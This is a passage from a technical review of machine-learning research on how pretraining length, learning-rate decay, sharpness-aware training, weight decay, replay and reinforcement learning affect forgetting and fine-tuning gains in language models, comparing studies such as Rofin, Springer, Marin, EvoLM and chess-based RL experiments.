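Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has definitively shown that language models follow this rule. Developers train these models on random batches, usually in a single pass, with algorithms that rescale each parameter's gradient, so the exact limit of 2/r probably doesn't apply. But several groups have found that sharpness rises when the learning rate falls.

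### Small steps forget less

The same reasoning applies to the learning rate in fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on Anthropic-HH at a range of constant rates until each model overfitted. They tracked loss on the fine-tuning data and average accuracy on six general tests, such as ARC and HellaSwag.

Fine-tuning always lowered the general scores, but among models with the same fine-tuning loss, those fine-tuned at a low learning rate kept more of their general ability. This is evidence against the idea that small models forget only because they have no room for both old and new knowledge, since models of the same size fitted the same data equally well but forgot different amounts. On the Tülu 3 dataset, most of the forgetting happened early in fine-tuning, and the scores then held steady.

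The team explained the gap by looking at single training steps. Each step rotated the model's internal representations roughly in proportion to its length, but the loss fell less than proportionally because longer steps partly overshoot. Suppose, for illustration, that a short step lowers the loss by 0.10 and rotates the representations by one degree, while a step twice as long lowers the loss by 0.16 and rotates them by two degrees. Lowering the loss by 0.8 then takes eight short steps, which add up to eight degrees, or five long ones, which add up to ten.

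Fine-tuning a later, sharper checkpoint at the same learning rate had the same effect as raising the rate. That would explain why a fine-tuning recipe that works for a half-trained model damages the finished one.

### SmolLM3 and Apertus

The strongest evidence that the learning rate causes the damage comes from two models whose rate stayed constant for most of pretraining. In both SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, sensitivity to noise stayed flat until the learning rate began to fall, then jumped. SmolLM3's forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues used sensitivity to noise as a stand-in for sharpness because they couldn't compute the true sharpness of models this large. In Pythia-14M, which is small enough for the exact calculation, the two measures followed each other closely throughout pretraining.

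The timing suggests that the decay causes the jump, because developers choose when the decay starts and it is unlikely to coincide with a natural stage of learning. It could more plausibly coincide with another change the developers made. The Apertus team changed its data mixture at the same token count at which it began the decay, so the new data could have caused part of the jump.

Rofin and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, and their one attempt at a causal test failed. They continued training SmolLM3 from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate decay, for 2,000 steps of 2 million tokens each. They kept the learning rate at 0.0002 in one copy and lowered it to zero over the last 1,000 steps in the other. Sharpness should have risen only in the second copy, but it followed a similar path in both and even seemed to drop slightly.

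The team suggests that the test may have failed because it used DCLM web text instead of SmolLM3's own mixture, or because the run was short. The decay lasted about 2 billion tokens, compared with 1.5 trillion in Apertus 8B, so the failed test is weak evidence against the learning-rate explanation. It suggests, though, that a low rate alone doesn't sharpen a model immediately. The model may also need many steps at that rate.

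### Training for flatness

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* tests whether keeping a model flat during pretraining reduces forgetting, as it should if sharpness is the cause. The team at Carnegie Mellon University, which includes members of Springer's group, pretrained models of 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens, or 100 to 3,200 tokens per parameter. They fine-tuned these models on code, two mathematics datasets, instructions and writing about music. In total, they did more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs.

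Their main tool was sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an existing training method that takes each step in two stages:

nearby point = parameters + 0.05 × (gradient ÷ length of gradient)

new parameters = parameters − learning rate × (gradient at the nearby point).

The first line moves the parameters a short way in the direction that increases the loss. The second returns to the original parameters and updates them using the gradient from the worse point. In a flat region, this gradient is nearly the same as the one at the original parameters, so the update is close to an ordinary gradient step. In a narrow channel, the two gradients differ a lot, and the update pushes the model out of the channel. Each step needs two gradients, so SAM roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

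The team fine-tuned every model at many learning rates, then compared forgetting between models that had reached the same loss on the new data. After 192 billion tokens of pretraining, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss of an ordinary 60-million-parameter model by 0.5 and that of a SAM model by 0.1, which is 80% less forgetting. The benefit was smallest for the instruction data, Tülu 3, probably because it resembles web text more than code does. SAM's base models had a similar or slightly worse pretraining loss, so the improvement did not come from a better starting point.

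The team also tried two cheaper changes to the learning rate:

- **A higher peak.** The 60-million-parameter model reached its lowest pretraining loss with a peak rate of 0.0003. Higher peaks gave a worse base model but less forgetting for the same amount of learning.
- **A shorter decay.** With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, a decay over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss. A decay over the last 5%, the shortest they tried, gave the best results after fine-tuning on code.

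The decay result is the clearest evidence in this dispute. The models were the same size, trained on 192 billion tokens each, and ended at the same learning rate, a tenth of the peak. Those with longer decays forgot more, which token count can't explain. The models had only 60 million parameters, though, and the advantage of a 5% decay might not carry over to a run of 15 trillion tokens.

Using SAM only during the decay phase kept much of the benefit and took about 10% more compute, which made a larger test feasible. The team took OLMo-2-1B after 4 trillion tokens and trained it for another 50 billion, once in the ordinary way and once with SAM. The base models averaged nearly the same scores on ten benchmarks, 43.2 and 42.9. The table shows how much less the SAM model lost when the team then changed it.

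| Change to the base model | Reduction in lost benchmark points |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on Tülu 3 (instructions) | 35% |
| Fine-tuning on MusicPile (music) | no improvement |
| Storing each parameter in 4 bits | 40% |

Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 means rounding it to one of 16 values. This changes the weights without further training, so it isolates fragility better than fine-tuning does. The percentages can exaggerate the benefit. If fine-tuning lowers a model's benchmark score by three points, a 31% reduction in that loss is about one point.

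### Springer's runs that all decayed to zero

The controlled experiments of Springer and colleagues are evidence against the learning-rate explanation. Their small models were consistently more fragile after longer pretraining runs, even though every run's cosine schedule ended at a learning rate of zero. If the final rate alone decided how fragile a model becomes, runs of 4 billion and 128 billion tokens should have been equally fragile.

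However, two runs with the same final learning rate can decay differently, because a cosine schedule stretches with the run. The rate stays below about 2% of its peak for the last tenth of training, which is 400 million tokens in the shorter run and 12.8 billion in the longer one. The longer run therefore has far more steps at very low rates in which to move into a narrow channel. The decay-length experiment and the failure of Rofin's very brief decay to sharpen SmolLM3 also suggest that the time a model spends at low rates matters, not just the final rate. If so, Springer's result is compatible with the learning-rate explanation.

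That reading would also narrow the dispute, because token count and decay would be parts of the same cause. In most real schedules the learning rate decays over a fixed share of the run, so a longer run trains on more tokens at a low rate. A developer could avoid this by keeping the decay short as the run gets longer.

The Carnegie Mellon experiments have a related weakness. Their ordinary models also became more fragile with more tokens, which the team presents as confirming Springer's finding. But the team chose the peak learning rate that gave the lowest pretraining loss for each run length, and that rate fell as the runs got longer. For the 60-million-parameter model, it was 0.001 at 12 billion tokens and 0.0003 at 192 billion. The same paper shows that lower peaks make a model forget more, so part of the apparent effect of tokens must come from the lower peak, though how much is unclear.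 The comparisons between SAM and ordinary training avoid this problem because both used the same rates.

### Marin's deeper decays

The Marin team had the opposite experience with its 8-billion-parameter model. After the first learning-rate decay, at 4.78 trillion tokens, the model did poorly after supervised fine-tuning. Loss dropped sharply for Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on their second pass through the fine-tuning data, a sign that they had absorbed the examples on the first pass, but it did not for Marin's model. The team noticed that it had lowered the learning rate only to 0.00017, closer to OLMo 2's peak rate than to its final rate, and suspected that the model was unfinished.

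In a side experiment named Raccoon, the team continued from that checkpoint and lowered the learning rate from 0.00017 to 0.000017 over about 100 billion tokens. Performance after fine-tuning improved, but the training loss, which should have kept falling, began to rise slowly. Resetting the optimizer and switching off weight decay did not help.

A second experiment, Spoonbill, ended its learning rate decay at 0.00003, the final rate of OLMo 2, and mixed in a little instruction data. The loss slowly rose again. The team tracked the size of each part of the network and found that the output layer's weights were growing out of control. Adding z-loss, a small penalty on the scores that the model converts into probabilities, fixed the problem. The team used both the deeper decay and z-loss in the main run.

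Marin's evidence for deeper learning-rate decay is weak. The retrospective gives no scores for the improvement in Raccoon, and the faulty output layer may have affected the results. Still, the evidence is consistent with an earlier finding by Qi and colleagues. Their small models did much better after mathematics fine-tuning if they had completed a full learning-rate schedule than if they came from the middle of a longer run.

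The Marin and Rofin results probably conflict mostly because the two teams measured different things. The Marin team wanted the model to learn from fine-tuning data. Rofin and colleagues, who measured how much general ability the model lost as it learned, argue that a sharper model learns new features faster and also loses old ones faster. On that account, Marin's deeper decay made the model easier to fine-tune but also more likely to lose abilities it already had.

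Results from the finished Marin model are consistent with this. The team fine-tuned it at a learning rate of 0.00017, ten times the final pretraining rate. The fine-tuned model did well on instruction following but scored 61.6 on MMLU, against 67.6 for the base model with five solved examples in the prompt. The prompts differed, so not all of the drop is forgetting, but the team calls it a degradation and plans to reduce it.

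### Long training at a constant rate

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026), a study from the AI company Zyphra, avoids learning-rate decay by keeping the rate constant after warm-up. Models of 5 million to 314 million parameters trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then 5 billion of Chinese, and so on through eight languages, then repeated the cycle with fresh text. After each cycle, the researchers copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

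At first, more pretraining made most of the larger models learn Vietnamese faster, but eventually every model learned it more slowly. The two smallest declined from the first cycle onwards, and the 83-million-parameter model declined after the seventh, at about 280 billion tokens. Learning-rate decay and a stale optimizer can't be the cause, because the learning rate never decayed within a cycle and the researchers reset the optimizer for each language. Switching languages is not the whole cause either, because three small models trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages also eventually learned more slowly.

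Token count does seem to do a different kind of harm by itself, making these models worse at learning something new. Rofin's noise test and forgetting scores measure how easily a model loses what it already knows, and Apertus 8B's sensitivity to noise did not rise over most of its 13.5 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. OLMo-1B showed both symptoms after fine-tuning, with lower scores on ARC and PIQA, which test old abilities, and on AlpacaEval, which tests the new one. Learning rate decay could account for much of the loss of old abilities, and token count for some of the lower AlpacaEval score, but nobody has tested both effects on the same models.

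The researchers also looked for a cause inside the networks. Weights grew, many units became almost inactive, and some attention heads stopped distinguishing between words, but none of these changes reliably tracked the slowdown. In the 106-million-parameter model, for instance, average weight size fell for twelve cycles while the model's learning slowed.

### Whether a larger model postpones the problem

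Larger models lasted longer before they slowed down. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula to the point at which each model learned Vietnamese fastest:

number of 5-billion-token tasks = 0.000013 × parameters^0.83.

The exponent is below 1, so doubling the parameters postpones the turning point by only about 77%. The table applies the formula, with its unrounded exponent of 0.8269, to the sizes of some open models.

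| Parameters | Predicted turning point (trillion tokens) | Tokens per parameter at that point | An actual run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.8 | 1,800 | OLMo-1B, 3.1 trillion |
| 3 billion | 4.5 | 1,500 | SmolLM3 3B, about 11 trillion |
| 8 billion | 10 | 1,260 | Llama 3 8B, 15 trillion |
| 70 billion | 60 | 860 | Apertus 70B, 15 trillion |

The researchers note that the predicted turning point for a 1-billion-parameter model is close to the pretraining length at which OLMo-1B began to decline, and that a turning point of 9 trillion tokens for 7 billion parameters would explain why OLMo-2-7B showed no decline at 3 trillion. This is encouraging, but the evidence is only one rough match and one model that had not declined. An 8-billion-parameter model is also 25 times larger than the largest they tested, and they fitted the formula to models that switched language every 5 billion tokens,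 which ordinary pretraining runs do not do.

The decline after the turning point is also slow. The 27-million-parameter model took about 320 billion tokens to become slower at learning Vietnamese than it was after the first cycle, which is more than three times the formula's turning point for its size. A model somewhat past the turning point could still learn better than it did early in training.

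Making a model larger seems to help less with forgetting if the number of training tokens grows with it. The Carnegie Mellon team compared models at 800 tokens per parameter and found a larger gap between SAM and ordinary training at 60 and 150 million parameters than at 20 million. If anything, the larger models had more to gain from a flatter solution. A developer who adds parameters and keeps the token count fixed should do better on both measures, but the model will be more expensive.

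### Remedies during pretraining

Increasing weight decay, which pulls the parameters more strongly towards zero, requires no extra compute. Developers usually set its strength to 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters with different weight decay strengths, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including mathematics, medicine and safety.

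At 20 tokens per parameter, a weight decay of 1.0 gave the best results on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. At 140 tokens per parameter, 0.3 gave the best results, though the default of 0.1 gave the better base model. The pretraining loss of that 1-billion-parameter model was 2.609 at 0.1, 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0, yet the models trained at 0.3 and 1.0 both did noticeably better after fine-tuning. A developer choosing by pretraining loss alone would therefore have picked the worst of the three for fine-tuning. The 0.012-nat difference in loss between 0.1 and 0.3 is about what an 8-billion-parameter model gains by going from 15 to 30 trillion tokens.

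Han and colleagues caution that the best weight decay strength fell as training got longer and may keep falling beyond 140 tokens per parameter. They think lower pretraining loss may matter more than easier fine-tuning in very long runs. They measured how well the models learned the new tasks but not how much they forgot, so the evidence for higher weight decay is stronger for slow learning than for forgetting.

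Another option is to fine-tune from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate decays. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, pretrained 150-million-parameter models and then taught them a subject from 4 million tokens. In the usual procedure, pretraining ends with a full decay and fine-tuning starts with a new schedule. When they kept the learning rate high through pretraining and decayed it only while teaching the new subject, the model learned as much as the usual procedure would from 2.8 times as much instruction data, 6.4 times as much mathematics or 9.9 times as much code.

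Those are large effects, and Kotha and Liang ask developers to publish the model and the optimizer's internal state from before the decay. But the experiment changed several things at once, including whether the optimizer kept its state, so the effect of the decay alone could be smaller. The models had also trained on only about 27 tokens per parameter. Rofin and colleagues cite work by Yano and colleagues that leaves the decay out of pretraining.

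### Remedies during fine-tuning

Someone who downloads a finished model can change only the fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest learning rate that doesn't harm performance on the new task. Too low a rate can leave the new task half learned, and their results don't show how to choose the right one.

Replay mixes general text back into the fine-tuning data. Researchers have long used it to prevent forgetting, but Kotha and Liang found that it also improved learning of the new subject. With the best share of web text, the small models learned as much as they would have from up to 1.87 times as much target data. For code, which is rare in the web text they used, the figure was only 1.09 times. Replay helped most when the subject had been missing from pretraining, and it stopped helping when pretraining had already included most of the target data.

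They then tested replay on Llama 3.1 8B, which had far more pretraining for its size than their small models. Replaying ordinary instruction data raised its accuracy at navigating websites by up to 4.5%, and replaying web text raised its score on a Basque reasoning test by 2%. Meta hasn't released the original pretraining data, so they used public substitutes. Replay therefore works without the exact data, but it lengthens fine-tuning. If half the steps go to general text, the run takes twice as long.

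Loss smoothing, the method of Patil and colleagues, uses general text only at the beginning. The model trains on

(1 − a) × pretraining loss + a × fine-tuning loss,

and a rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first part of fine-tuning. With this method, OLMo-1B no longer declined with longer pretraining, and constant replay also reduced the damage. The researchers think that the early steps of ordinary fine-tuning do the most harm, because the model suddenly gets large corrections and nothing tells it which abilities to keep. A slow start could also have helped simply by acting as a gentler warm-up of the learning rate, but in tests on small image classifiers they found that this did not explain the benefit. Continuing the mixture for too long made those classifiers worse at the new task.

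These results weaken the case for stopping pretraining early. If a gentler start to fine-tuning can recover most of the performance OLMo-1B seemed to lose from the extra tokens, a developer can usually take the better base model and adapt the fine-tuning. However, the recovery was shown on only one 1-billion-parameter model, and a low learning rate, replay and smoothing all add compute or need data that not every user has.

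### An experiment to separate tokens from decay

An experiment that varied training length and decay separately would go a long way towards settling the question. A team would take one long run at a constant learning rate and an unchanged data mixture, and copy the model at several points. From each point, one copy would get no decay and another would get a decay of the same length, say 100 billion tokens, on the same text. The sensitivity to noise and the forgetting after fine-tuning should then follow one of these patterns:

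| Cause of the fragility | Copies without decay | Copies with the same short decay |
|---|---|---|
| Decay alone | equally robust at every length | more fragile, by the same amount at every length |
| Tokens alone | more fragile as the run gets longer | the same rise, with no extra harm from the decay |
| Both | more fragile as the run gets longer | more fragile still |

A third set of copies, each with a learning rate decay lasting a tenth of its run, would test whether time spent at low rates explains Springer's controlled results. If it does, longer runs would make the copies in this set more fragile, but not the copies with a fixed-length decay.

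Apertus 8B would suit this test up to 7 trillion tokens, because its data mixture and learning rate stayed the same until then. Four decays of 100 billion tokens each would take less than 3% of the compute for the original run. But at 7 trillion tokens the model had trained on only 875 tokens per parameter, about a third of the ratio at which OLMo-1B declined, so the team would also need a smaller model trained on more tokens per parameter. Training a 60-million-parameter model on 192 billion tokens takes about a ten-thousandth of the compute of Llama 3 8B, so a university group could run a full grid of training lengths, peak learning rates and decays.

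During fine-tuning, each copy should get its own best learning rate, and the team should report both its scores on the new task and how much worse it got on the old ones. A model that forgets more but learns faster could still be better for someone who needs it for only one job.

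## Whether longer pretraining raises or lowers the gain from fine-tuning

Whether longer pretraining makes a base model more useful for fine-tuning depends partly on forgetting. It also depends on how we measure the benefit of fine-tuning, because longer pretraining can raise one measure and lower another.

### Score, gain and slope

The simplest measure is the model's score after fine-tuning. The gain is that score minus the base model's score on the same test. The slope is how many points the score rises with each tenfold increase in fine-tuning compute. In this invented example, a developer applies the same reinforcement learning to two checkpoints of one model.

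| | Checkpoint at 1 trillion tokens | Checkpoint at 8 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 30% |
| After a short run of RL | 40% | 50% |
| After a run with ten times the compute | 48% | 62% |
| Gain over the base model | 38 points | 32 points |
| Slope (points per tenfold compute) | 8 | 12 |

The extra pretraining raised the final score by 14 points and made the slope steeper, but it lowered the gain from fine-tuning by 6 points. Reporting only the gain would correctly show that fine-tuning helps the later checkpoint less, but it would omit that this checkpoint scores higher throughout.

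The gain shrinks here because the later checkpoint could already do some of what fine-tuning teaches. A gain can also look too large if the base model mainly lacked the answer format, which a little fine-tuning fixes.

Springer and colleagues defined catastrophic overtraining as a fall in the fine-tuned model's score with longer pretraining, so a shrinking gain from fine-tuning is not evidence of it. If the base model's score and the gain both rise on a test, the fine-tuned model's score must rise too, which rules out catastrophic overtraining on that test.

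### Progress that only fine-tuning reveals

In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints from across OLMo-1B's three-trillion-token pretraining run. They trained each checkpoint separately on four tasks, with 6,000 examples per task: summarising articles, writing questions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and spotting paraphrases. They also gave each checkpoint general instruction tuning and repeated some tests on the finished Llama 3 8B. In all, they used 18 datasets.

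On some datasets, such as HellaSwag, the base model improved early and levelled off by about 1.4 trillion tokens, and fine-tuning added almost nothing at any checkpoint. On the others, such as MNLI, the base model never improved. MNLI asks whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The finished base model scored 32.7% on it, about what guessing among the three labels would give, and the fine-tuned model scored 79.2%.

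The table gives each group's average gain from fine-tuning, in points. The token counts are approximate, based on about 4.2 million tokens per training step.

| Pretraining tokens | Tasks the base model learned | Tasks the base model did not learn |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| 75 billion | 4.8 | 14.9 |
| 1.4 trillion | 0.4 | 28.6 |
| 1.8 trillion | 1.0 | 29.7 |
| 2.1 trillion | 3.0 | 30.4 |
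| 2.5 trillion | 2.7 | 29.7 |
| 3.1 trillion | 2.1 | 26.4 |
| Released model | −0.5 | 29.0 |

In the right-hand column, the gain from fine-tuning grew almost fivefold while the base model's scores stayed flat, so the fine-tuned scores must have risen by as much as the gain did. The model was learning something useful about these tasks during pretraining, but testing the base model could not have shown it.

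Sun and Dredze write that earlier checkpoints gain more from fine-tuning than later ones, but in their averages the gain rises with pretraining up to about two trillion tokens and then shows no clear trend. The last two rows, both from the end of the run, differ by 2.6 points, so the small dip after 2.1 trillion tokens may well be noise. Sun and Dredze fine-tuned each checkpoint only once and chose the learning rate from three options. Their results neither confirm nor refute the decline that Springer and colleagues found in the same model after 2.5 trillion tokens.

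They concluded that a developer could stop pretraining early without much harm to the fine-tuned model. That is reasonable for OLMo-1B on these tasks, since nearly all of the gain had appeared by 1.4 trillion tokens. But that is already about 1,400 tokens per parameter, and they tested only the final checkpoint of Llama 3 8B, so they couldn't tell when a larger model levels off.

Longer pretraining made the fine-tuned model less sensitive to prompt format. Early checkpoints did well only when the test prompt had the same layout as the training examples, while later ones did about as well with a plain instruction. Longer pretraining did not prevent forgetting when models were fine-tuned on a classification task. Their scores on writing tasks fell by 61% on average across OLMo-1B's checkpoints, and by about the same share for Llama 3 8B. Fine-tuning on a writing task left OLMo-1B's classification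 scores almost unchanged.

### Chess as a test of pretraining and reinforcement learning

The effect of longer pretraining on fine-tuning gains matters most in reinforcement learning (RL), which can take a large share of a developer's compute. Measuring it requires many pretraining runs and many long RL runs, which would be very expensive with ordinary language models. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess instead, because a small model can learn it reasonably well and a program can check every move.

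They wrote each chess move as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a flag for special cases such as castling. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on 200 million to 52 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing one. In reinforcement learning, the models solved chess puzzles and received a reward of 1 if every move was correct and 0 otherwise.

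Because RL took the most compute, the team ran it on only four model sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters. For each size, they started RL from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining, which gave 36 combinations. The scores below are for puzzles in the third and fourth of five difficulty levels, which were hard enough that no model came close to solving them all.

A model's pretraining loss turned out to be a very good predictor of its score after RL. The rank correlation was between −0.93 and −0.99, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always went with a higher score. The slope rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84. The team combined the two findings in one formula:

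score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref).

L is the pretraining loss on held-out games, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the compute used for RL. C_ref is fixed at 10²⁰ operations. When C equals C_ref, the second part is zero, so f(L) is the score after 10²⁰ operations of RL. The function g(N, T) is the slope.

For the score, the fit was

f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 × L).

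A loss of 0.50 gives a score of 24% after RL, and a loss of 0.48 gives 30%. The fit for scores before RL is less tight and gives about 10% and 13% for the same losses, so the gain from RL rises from about 14 points to about 18.

For the slope, the formula is

g(N, T) = a + b × log₁₀ T + c × log₁₀ N,

with b between 0.016 and 0.019 and c between 0.004 and 0.014, depending on which model size the team left out of the fit. Ten times as many pretraining tokens therefore add only about 1.7 points to what each tenfold increase in RL compute achieves. Ten times as many parameters add 0.4 to 1.4 points. On these puzzles, longer pretraining raised the score, the gain and the slope together, but most of its benefit was in the score.

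### Where the chess formula works

A model's score during RL follows an S-shaped curve, and the straight line in the formula is an approximation to its middle. At any point on the full curve, the slope is proportional to

(share of the climb already completed) × (points left to the ceiling).

The slope is small when RL has barely started to help and again near the ceiling. On the easiest puzzles, the 200- and 680-million-parameter models were soon close to the ceiling, so their slopes were low. Someone who measured only the slope on an easy test could conclude that more pretraining had made a model harder to fine-tune, when the model actually had no puzzles left to learn from.

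The performance ceiling for RL depends on pretraining. Only the 20-million-parameter models had enough RL to come near their ceilings, which were estimated at 12% to 47% and were higher for models with a lower pretraining loss. Even unlimited RL would therefore not have made up for weak pretraining in these models.

The team tested the formula by leaving out one run at a time and predicting it from the others. The typical error was about 2 points, or 1 point when the formula used the run's measured loss instead of a forecast of it. Leaving out all the 680-million-parameter models raised the error to nearly 5 points. The formula predicts how high a run's scores are better than how they change during RL. When it used a forecast loss, its predictions for the typical run were worse than a flat line through that run's own average, partly because many runs barely improved and a flat line already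 fit them well. I would expect the predicted slope to become inaccurate first if the formula were applied to larger models.

 Shen and colleagues likewise call the slope the noisier half of their formula.

### How much compute to spend on reinforcement learning

With a fixed compute budget, every operation spent on RL is one fewer for pretraining. RL takes about 10 operations per parameter for each token the model reads or writes, while pretraining takes 6. The RL total consists of 2 to write the answer, 2 to compare it with a reference copy of the model, and 6 to train on it.

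For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of the budget for RL rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. At small budgets, the model learned too little in pretraining for extra RL to make up for it. At large budgets, pretraining had reached diminishing returns, and RL added more per operation. When Shen and colleagues also used their formula to choose the model size, the best RL share rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. Scores changed little even some distance from these optimal values.

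The best number of pretraining tokens stayed close to the compute-optimal number for the compute left after RL. RL therefore gave no additional reason to overtrain, although this calculation leaves out the compute needed to serve the model.

These shares apply to a model that gets one attempt at each puzzle. When the team counted a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, RL helped the smallest model tested, which had 20 million parameters, but did little for the larger ones, and extra pretraining was often a better use of compute. Developers of larger models who plan to allow many attempts therefore have more reason to put compute into pretraining. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted a correct move that had started with a probability below 5%, and sometimes strengthened a wrong one.

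### The mathematics check and EvoLM

Chess has no general knowledge to learn and no ambiguous answers, so the team repeated the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model. They pretrained it on 200 billion tokens, most of them mathematical web text, and took 14 checkpoints from 10 billion tokens onward. Each checkpoint got its own learning-rate decay over 5 billion tokens, which avoids most of the distortion from unfinished checkpoints. After the same supervised fine-tuning and RL on mathematics problems, checkpoints with a lower pretraining loss scored higher, and the slope again rose almost linearly with the logarithm of tokens.

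The check uses only one model size, so the loss falls whenever the token count rises, and the results can't separate the effect of one from the other. It also stops at about 200 tokens per parameter, a tenth of Llama 3 8B's ratio.

EvoLM, by Qi and colleagues, seems to contradict it. In its experiments, web text beyond 80 billion tokens added little to a 1-billion-parameter model's mathematics scores, with or without RL.

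The most likely reason is how closely the pretraining text matches the task. The chess models read chess before solving chess puzzles, and the mathematics model read mostly mathematics. Qi and colleagues added general web text to models that all had the same 42 billion tokens of mathematics. More web text makes a model better at predicting web text, but probably improves its predictions of mathematics much less. When the team varied the amount of mathematics text instead, RL produced larger gains as that amount increased. With no mathematics text, RL sometimes left the model worse than supervised fine-tuning alone.

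The two experiments also cover different parts of the loss curve. According to Hoffmann's formula with the published constants, a model's loss on web text falls by about 0.37 nats between 10 and 200 billion tokens, but by only 0.12 between 80 and 320 billion. If the score after RL follows the loss, it should improve much less over the second range. Shen and colleagues attribute EvoLM's plateau to diminishing returns in pretraining loss that carry over into RL, not to a conflict between the two stages.

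The gain also depends on how accuracy is measured. On mathematics, RL raised the accuracy of EvoLM's most common answer out of 16 by 7.3 points after 80 billion tokens and by 8.9 points after 320 billion. For a single answer, the gain was about 6 points at both lengths. The gain therefore held steady or grew slightly, even though the final scores rose slowly. Every model in that comparison had the same amount of RL, so the slope of accuracy against the amount of RL is unknown. In the chess formula, four times as many tokens would add only about one point to the slope, which would be hard to detect in an experiment like this.

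None of these explanations accounts for EvoLM's small decline outside mathematics, where the gain from RL also shrank, from 6.4 to 5.1 points.

### Reinforcement learning on barely pretrained models

Developers usually finish pretraining before they start RL. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how early RL can begin. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and applied RL to its checkpoints without supervised fine-tuning.

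RL raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% for a checkpoint pretrained on 4 billion tokens, a fifth of the compute-optimal number. From 10 billion tokens onward, RL alone matched the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by RL on this test.

The 18% comes from a favourable run. With checkpoints from before 10 billion tokens, some runs failed while others that differed only in their random seed succeeded, and the failures did not show in the training rewards. In a failed run, the model's reward on held-out problems stayed at the 10% it could earn for formatting its answers properly. The early checkpoints also came from partway through a cosine learning-rate schedule, so a model trained on 4 billion tokens with a completed schedule might have done better.

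RL alone did worse on MATH, the harder benchmark, where it trailed the usual sequence throughout pretraining. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same text scored higher both before and after RL, but gained no more from RL. The original model gained much more from RL after training on 10 billion more tokens of mostly mathematical text. The larger model had been trained on only about 12 tokens per parameter, which put it at a slight disadvantage in this comparison. But EvoLM reported a similar result with more pretraining. After 160 billion tokens, RL added 8.4 points in mathematics to its 4-billion-parameter model and 8.3 points to its 1-billion-parameter model, although the larger model was already well ahead.

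Supervised fine-tuning also lowered scores on six general benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while RL alone left them almost unchanged. RL alone raised the chance that at least one of 32 answers was correct, whereas RL after supervised fine-tuning slightly lowered it. Springer and colleagues measured forgetting from supervised fine-tuning alone, so their results may overstate how much a model would lose when fine-tuned mainly with RL. However, Bansal and colleagues worked with at most 60 billion tokens, and nobody has repeated the comparison on a heavily overtrained model.

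### Putting the fine-tuning data into pretraining

The match between pretraining text and task suggests that a company in a narrow field could use its own text in pretraining, rather than saving it for fine-tuning as it normally would. With 300 million tokens, it could repeat them many times so that they make up 1% to 5% of the pretraining tokens, and then fine-tune on them as usual.

With 200 billion pretraining tokens, 1-billion-parameter models that see a field's text in both pretraining and fine-tuning predict unseen text from that field better than models that see it only in fine-tuning, and they forget less general knowledge. On mathematical proofs, such a model beats a 3-billion-parameter model with ordinary pretraining and the same fine-tuning. The method closes 81% of the gap between the two sizes on symbolic music, but only 23% on chemistry, which is closer to ordinary web text.

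Repeating data does less harm during pretraining. A model trained only on a small dataset starts to memorise it after about five passes, but dozens of passes do little harm when the data is mixed with general text. A model pretrained on this mixture also starts fine-tuning with a lower loss on the dataset's field, so it has less to learn and can stop sooner. Fine-tuning therefore improves it less, but it still ends up better.

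The method doesn't carry over directly to today's longest runs. In a 15-trillion-token run, a 2% share would repeat 300 million tokens about 1,000 times. Limiting the repetition to 30 passes would reduce the share to about 0.06%, and nobody has tested whether so small a share still helps. Anyone who starts from a finished model can't use the method either, although continued pretraining on the field's text is a partial substitute.

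### Choosing a base model to fine-tune

Someone choosing among finished models should compare their scores after a small trial of the planned fine-tuning. Base models' scores can hide progress, as on MNLI, and the gain from fine-tuning tends to be larger for models that start with low scores.

A short trial can still mislead if the planned run is much longer. Suppose model A scores 50% after a small trial and 54% after one with ten times the compute, while model B scores 46% and 53%. Their slopes are 4 and 7 points per tenfold increase. If both lines continue, B catches up after

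10^(4/3) ≈ 22

times the compute of the small trial. Two trials of different lengths are enough for this estimate, though the lines will bend as the scores approach a ceiling.

When full trials take too much compute, simpler measurements of the base model can help predict the result. Bansal and colleagues gave base models several attempts at each problem, with solved examples in the prompt, and found that the share of problems a model solved at least once was a good predictor of its score after RL. Loss on a sample of text from the field should help too, compared per byte if the models use different tokenizers.

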